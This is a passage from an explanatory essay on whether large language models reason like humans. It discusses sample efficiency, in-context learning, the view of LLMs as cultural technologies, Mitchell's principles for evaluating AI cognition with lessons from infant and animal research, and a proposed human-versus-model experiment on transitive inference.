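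Compactness has a better claim to being a requirement of intelligence, because a compact idea often applies to cases other than the ones it came from. But Krakauer and colleagues call it the hallmark of intelligence "for our cognitively limited species". If people need compact ideas because they can't remember much, a mind with a much larger memory might be intelligent without them. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues try to separate what intelligence requires from what people merely happen to have evolved. A need for compact ideas could belong in either category.

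Krakauer and colleagues could reply that a system cannot have memorized the answers to problems nobody has met, so if it copes with many such problems, it must have some compact ideas. That is probably right, but it makes success on new problems evidence of those ideas, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that intelligence is "only incidentally a matter of capability".

When comparing models with people, the kind of efficiency that matters most is learning from few examples. A new situation usually offers only a few, so a system that needs thousands will fail there, however capable it is elsewhere. Its ability therefore can't be very general.

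### Evolution and the internet

People learn from far less text than LLMs do. Someone who took in 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about a billion words in 20 years, which is a tiny part of the text on the public internet. Children learn from much less. The psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote in 2017 that they learn a great deal with little input from parents or teachers. They also learn by looking at and handling things, so a word count leaves out much of what they take in.

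People also start with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, which might count as prior training. Krakauer and colleagues' own framework suggests it should. They class organisms as knowledge-in systems and credit evolution with the brain's spatial maps, which people also use for non-spatial purposes. They also concede that LLMs have never undergone natural selection for efficiency.

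But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can carry two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times as much. Genes don't encode English or calculus. Evolution more likely gave people good ways of learning and some useful starting assumptions, and left them to learn most of what they know.

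Whether to count evolution depends on the purpose of the comparison. A comparison of what it took to produce a human mind and an LLM should count both evolution and the LLM's training. But to find out how each will cope with a new problem, we can leave out both and measure how much experience an adult and a trained model need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn a new game efficiently even if its training was very inefficient.

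### Learning from one sentence

Krakauer and colleagues also argue that people can reorganise what they know after a single sentence of instruction. They describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols, one for each context. Through trial and error, neural activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, took on a structure from which the current context could be inferred. In people, a spoken explanation could produce the same structure within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that this effect of instruction "has yet to be demonstrated in an LLM".

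LLMs can pick up a task from a short text in the prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. GPT-3, for example, could solve the problem of the tumour and the rays only after it had read the story about the general. If the test is whether a few sentences can produce a new ability at once, models passed it years ago. But they don't always benefit. The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested did no better at the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt explained the whole method.

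The experiment on people measured the activity of neurons, not the strength of the connections between them. The closest equivalent in an LLM is its activations, which change with every prompt. So a prompt might reorganise a model even though it leaves the parameters as they were. To match the human result, researchers would have to show that an instruction gives the activations a suitable structure and that the model uses it. Krakauer and colleagues don't cite any failed attempt to find this in an LLM.

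Memory is a more important difference. A person who has understood a rule often remembers it the next day, but an LLM loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves notes for it or trains it further.

Some researchers have used in-context learning to argue that LLMs' abilities are less impressive than they look. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Lu and colleagues tested four families of older models on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than chance on all but two tasks. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities came from in-context learning. But the ability to pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples is a large part of what Krakauer and colleagues mean by intelligence. Lu and colleagues therefore explain the separate abilities by attributing a more general one to the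 models.

### Libraries or minds?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, see LLMs as a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, as they already do with print, library catalogues and markets. They think it is a mistake to treat LLMs mainly as intelligent agents. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know without including the details, and an LLM does something similar for a huge body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, calls LLMs "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

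Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, illustrates the contrast with two stories. She told the Templeton Foundation that the popular story of AI as a golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control, doesn't capture what current systems do, and she offered the tale of stone soup instead. In the usual version, strangers promise a village soup made from a stone, and the villagers supply the real ingredients. Farrell and colleagues similarly say that LLMs owe their success less to their algorithms than to libraries, the web and a great deal of human work.

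They add that people and animals can perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it and set themselves new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do all this one day, but don't think scaling up LLMs will produce one.

This describes well where LLMs get their knowledge, but it doesn't rule out intelligence, since teachers also pass on what other people discovered. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, responds to a cruder version of the view. It grants that phrases such as "just next-token prediction" are not entirely wrong about the mechanism, but says that people who use them to dismiss AI misunderstand complex systems. Chen and colleagues agree that language stores compressed human knowledge, but note that LLMs can apply it to tasks that go beyond language, such as suggesting which experiment to run next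 in materials science.

New proofs are a bigger problem for the comparison with libraries, because a library can't contain a proof that nobody has written. Farrell and colleagues say that LLMs reorganise information as well as retrieving it. But if reorganising other people's work can produce a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, then reorganising includes much of what mathematicians do. Some abilities that Farrell and colleagues reserve for agents also look less distinctive now. In ARC-AGI-3, models explored unfamiliar games and worked out the rules, although the games had fixed goals.

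In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi describe LLMs as coarse-grainings of their training text. They add that neural networks use coarse-grainings internally, some of which may not match any human concept. Krakauer and colleagues call an LLM's ability emergent only if the model uses internal coarse-grainings of this kind. Someone who regards LLMs as cultural technologies can therefore accept an important part of the case for emergence. Farrell and Shalizi mainly deny that LLMs are agents with aims of their own, and a system without such aims could still reason.

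## Experiments that could settle the question

Some disputes about how LLMs reason remain open because researchers left out an obvious comparison with humans. Nobody gave the problem about the small kiwis to schoolchildren, and nobody asked people to write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a board. Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't just ask their subjects what they know. She proposed six principles in a 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. She wrote them up in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and later in an AI Magazine article, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026).

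### The six principles

Each principle would change how researchers test models and report the results:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things. A smiling baby is probably happy, but a monkey with the same expression is terrified. Researchers would stop assuming that a bar exam score means the same for a model as for a law graduate.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments. A paper that claims an ability would name the other ways a model could have got the answers, and test for them.
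3. Write new variations of the test items. Papers would report accuracy on altered items as well as on the originals.
4. Be curious about mechanisms. Researchers would at least ask for the rule behind an answer, as Beger and colleagues did with grid puzzles.
5. Separate performance from competence. Before deciding that a model lacks an ability, researchers would check whether something unrelated caused the failure, such as trouble reading a grid from an image.
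6. Analyse failures and welcome negative results. If a model got 88% on a test, the paper would also examine the other 12%, and journals would publish failed replications.

The psychologist Jean Piaget's work on babies illustrates the fifth principle. He noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later psychologists think babies do know, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

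Mitchell supports the sixth principle with a story from her career. She and a fellow graduate student designed a computer experiment to confirm a hypothesis their supervisor had published. The results contradicted it, and working out why led to a series of papers. She says people who publish negative results about AI get called "AI deniers" and are told that such results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast.

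Researchers have to apply these principles to both successes and failures. If they look for other explanations only when a model succeeds, or excuse its every failure, no result will change their minds. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that LLM researchers use the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to discount successes.

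### A clever horse and a helpful puppet

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed to do arithmetic, tell the time and identify the composer of a piece of music. People first suspected his trainer of giving him the answers, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

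The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers, and Hans failed. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face. The questioner's expression changed slightly when Hans reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw the change. The questioners didn't do this on purpose, and even Pfungst couldn't stop himself from doing it.

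Sending the trainer away had ruled out tricks by the trainer but not cues from other people. A control experiment rules out only the explanation it was designed to test. The mathematical problems that OpenAI's model solved in October 2026 meet Pfungst's standard in one respect, because the people who posed them didn't know the answers.

Mitchell's second case is about a 2007 study in which Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old babies a puppet show. A climber tried and failed to get up a hill. In one scene a character then pushed the climber up, and in another a different character pushed it down. Most of the babies later reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. The researchers concluded that babies judge others by how they treat third parties.

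Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, and thought the babies might simply have liked the bouncing. To test this, they changed when the climber bounced, with 16 ten-month-olds in each condition.

| When the climber bounced | Prediction if babies judge behaviour | Prediction if babies like bouncing | Babies who chose the helper |
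|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, after help | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| At the bottom, after hindrance | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| Both times | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

The results fit the bouncing explanation, though the groups were small. If babies chose at random, 12 or more out of 16 would pick the helper about 4% of the time. Hamlin (2015) responded in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with experiments on whether the climber looked towards its goal. These suggested that Scarf and colleagues' puppet show had made it hard for babies to see what the climber was trying to do.

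Then 37 laboratories on five continents repeated the study together. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that they tested 1,018 babies, used the data from 567, and found that 49% preferred the helper, about the rate expected by chance.

The argument has continued since Mitchell's account. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports that babies looked more at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. It also cites a pooled analysis that found a preference for helpers even with the failed replications included. Babies may look at helpers more reliably than they reach for them, or the hill scene may be a poor way to show helping.

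Researchers can argue about babies for twenty years because babies in 2026 are much the same as babies in 2007. But stronger models replaced GPT-3 and GPT-4 while researchers were still arguing over how those two models handled shuffled alphabets. Long debates about LLMs are practical mainly with models whose parameters are openly available, because anyone can keep an unchanged copy.

### Memory or a rule?

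Animals can also pass a test by memorising. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes chimpanzees that saw a picture and then had to choose the same picture from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but control tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in which situation, rather than matching pictures as a person would.

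Pigeons did much the same when researchers trained them with 24 pictures. With up to 768, the pigeons learned the general rule instead, presumably because there was too much to memorise. This is a reason not to assume that a model with more training data relies more on memory, since varied examples can make a general rule easier to learn than the individual examples.

Rane and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on transitive inference, such as concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o got 97% right when the items were animals in their true order of size, 92% with random strings of characters, and 78% with animals in a false order. The drop to 78% resembles the content effects that Lampinen and colleagues found in models and people.

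In another version, taken from animal research, GPT-4o learned by trial and error which of two words was "correct". The seven words used had a hidden order, and GPT-4o had seen only neighbouring words paired. When the researchers paired words that weren't neighbours, it chose correctly 40% of the time, no better than guessing.

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability for transitive inference. But feedback on pairs of words doesn't imply that the words have an order. In rock, paper, scissors, paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper doesn't beat scissors. GPT-4o may have failed because it didn't guess that there was an order, not because it couldn't reason from one.

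The developmental psychologist Michael Frank makes similar proposals in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023). As Mitchell summarises them, researchers should test robustness with several variations of each item, and generality with systematic variations on the concept. In a false-belief test, for instance, they could vary the item by replacing the popcorn with biscuits, and vary the concept by replacing the misleading label with a misleading map.

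### Comparisons that are fair to models

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people and machines can behave differently even when they have the same underlying ability, because different constraints limit their performance. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They probably know that things fall but have poor control of their hands.

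Firestone uses research on image-recognition networks to suggest three ways of making comparisons between people and machines fair. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made networks view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes that still fooled the networks also made the cat look more like a dog to people.

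Another experiment would put people under the same constraints as the machine. Image-recognition networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from a fixed list too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. For LLMs, researchers could give people ConceptARC's grids as digits instead of colours. That would show how much of the gap between people and LLMs in the rules they state came from the format.

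Researchers can also adapt the task to each subject, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) discuss how a test's extra demands can hide what a model knows. A model can do badly when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, yet assign a higher probability to the correct sentence. Its probabilities better measure whether it has learned the grammar.

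A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't have the right vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone's machine example is nine image networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, and the best network still failed after a million. If a system still fails after researchers have removed the likely obstacles, it probably lacks the ability.

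Andrew Lampinen, who led the study of content effects, showed how much a comparison can depend on giving people and models similar preparation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an earlier study in which people beat language models at matching each verb to the right noun in sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets wants are rusty." But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than the ones people had tried.

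### Would people pass the tests that models fail?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for comparing other minds with an exaggerated picture of human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that critics examine machines' scores closely but pay little attention to how they choose and score the human comparison.

When tested, people coped with the shuffled alphabets but failed half of Strachan and colleagues' altered false-belief stories. A robustness test can't show that a model is less reliable than a person without human scores, and PotARCin has none for its five uses of a rule.

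Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that researchers also need to take care when measuring human performance. Bored volunteers in an online study may do much worse than they would if they were paid for right answers, which would make a model look more human than it is.

### What each side should predict

For each of the three questions about LLMs, the table compares predictions using Scarf and colleagues' method. "Defenders" here are people who think models reason like humans.

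| Question | Experiment | Humanlike reasoning predicts | Memory or shortcuts predict | What would count against each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance | Give models and people old and new problems of equal difficulty, with the same instructions and practice | Models match people on both sets | Models do well on old problems and clearly worse on new ones | Defenders: a drop that people don't show. Sceptics: no drop on problems unlike anything in the training data |
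| Similar process | Compare mistakes item by item, then edit an intermediate step inside the model | Models make people's mistakes, and the edit changes the answer as the human method would | Mistakes follow cues that people ignore, and the edit does little | Defenders: equal scores but unrelated mistakes. Sceptics: shared mistakes that the training text can't explain, and edits that work |
| Equal generality | Teach a new rule with a few examples, then require it in many different tasks | Success on one task predicts success on the others as well as it does in people | Success is limited to familiar formats | Defenders: narrower transfer than people's in a fair test. Sceptics: equal transfer on tasks that sceptics chose |

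A third possibility is that a model has a general method unlike a person's. Such a model would do well in the experiments on performance and generality but not in the one on process. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who call LLMs' intelligence "alien", would accept that result.

### One experiment in detail

Transitive inference is a good subject for such an experiment because the answers are certain and a program can produce endless new items. Each item could use invented names and list its statements in scrambled order, such as "The dorn outranks the blick" and "The fep outranks the dorn." With eight names, the statements give the seven neighbouring pairs, and the solver has to work out the other 21. The best models of 2026 would probably solve short items perfectly, so the researchers would need to make the items hard enough for both people and models to make some mistakes.

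The human group might be 200 adults paid for right answers. They and the models would get the same instructions and the same practice items with feedback. Both groups would answer half the items with written working allowed (on paper for people, in a chain of thought for models) and half without. The defenders should write the instructions, since they are the ones likely to complain that a test was unfair to the models.

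Sceptics should write the altered versions. They might add an irrelevant statement about which creature is taller, or use real animals in a false order of size. Each item should also be paired with one that reverses every statement, so a solver can't get both right by favouring certain names.

The main result would be how much more the alterations hurt the model than they hurt people. If $M$ and $H$ are the accuracies of the model and the people, it is

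$$D=(M_{\text{plain}}-M_{\text{altered}})-(H_{\text{plain}}-H_{\text{altered}}).$$

Suppose the model falls from 96% to 81% and people fall from 90% to 86%. Then $D$ is 15 − 4, or 11 percentage points. If each of the four figures is based on 400 independent answers, the standard error is about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 answers each, it is about 6 points, and the result is much less certain.

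The model would answer each item five times in separate conversations. People would remember their first answer, so they would get five equivalent items with different names. Random slips would be spread over all types of item. If the model were always right on some types and always wrong on others, its errors would not be random and would probably come from a faulty method.

The researchers would also ask people and models to explain how they chose their answers. Judges would apply each explanation to new items without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. If they reached the same answers as the solver, including the wrong ones, the explanation would be good evidence of how the solver works. In a model with open parameters, researchers could swap two names in its internal representation of the order and see whether its answers changed to match.

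Both camps would publish their predictions before anyone collected data. Defenders might predict that $D$ will be below 5 points and sceptics that it will be above 10, and they could agree that anything in between favours neither. They should leave out predictions they share. People are more accurate about items that are further apart in an order, and Rane and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. This can't be evidence of distinctively human reasoning, because pigeons and macaques show the pattern too.

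This experiment would cover only one kind of reasoning. To test generality, researchers would have to repeat it with planning, causal reasoning, analogy and many other kinds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for comparing AI systems with people across human cognitive abilities, which could help researchers choose tasks.

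### What no experiment can settle

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Huili Chen, Stephen Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of observations and is right 83% of the time. The other uses the formula $d=\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and is right 76% of the time. Two scientists could agree on all this and still disagree about which system understands falling objects better, because one thinks understanding consists of getting answers right and the other thinks it requires the right kind of internal model.

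An experiment could show which system better handles times that aren't in the table, but not whether this is what "understanding" means. Some people also require the right kind of history, such as contact with the things the words describe, or conscious experience. Finding that $D$ is small would give those who require consciousness no reason to change their minds.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike people's can't be general. They are right to reject it, but "reasons like a human" can also mean using a similar method, and in that sense a different method does count against the claim. Researchers have to choose which meaning to test, how small a difference counts as equal, and whether to compare models with average adults or with experts, because measurement can't settle these questions.

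Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their pups, but less often as the pups grow up. Biologists call this "functional" teaching, a useful term because it describes the behaviour but leaves open whether the adults have any idea what the pups know. Rane and colleagues suggest using the word the same way for language models, so that a model has "functional" theory of mind when it passes the tests but nobody knows how.
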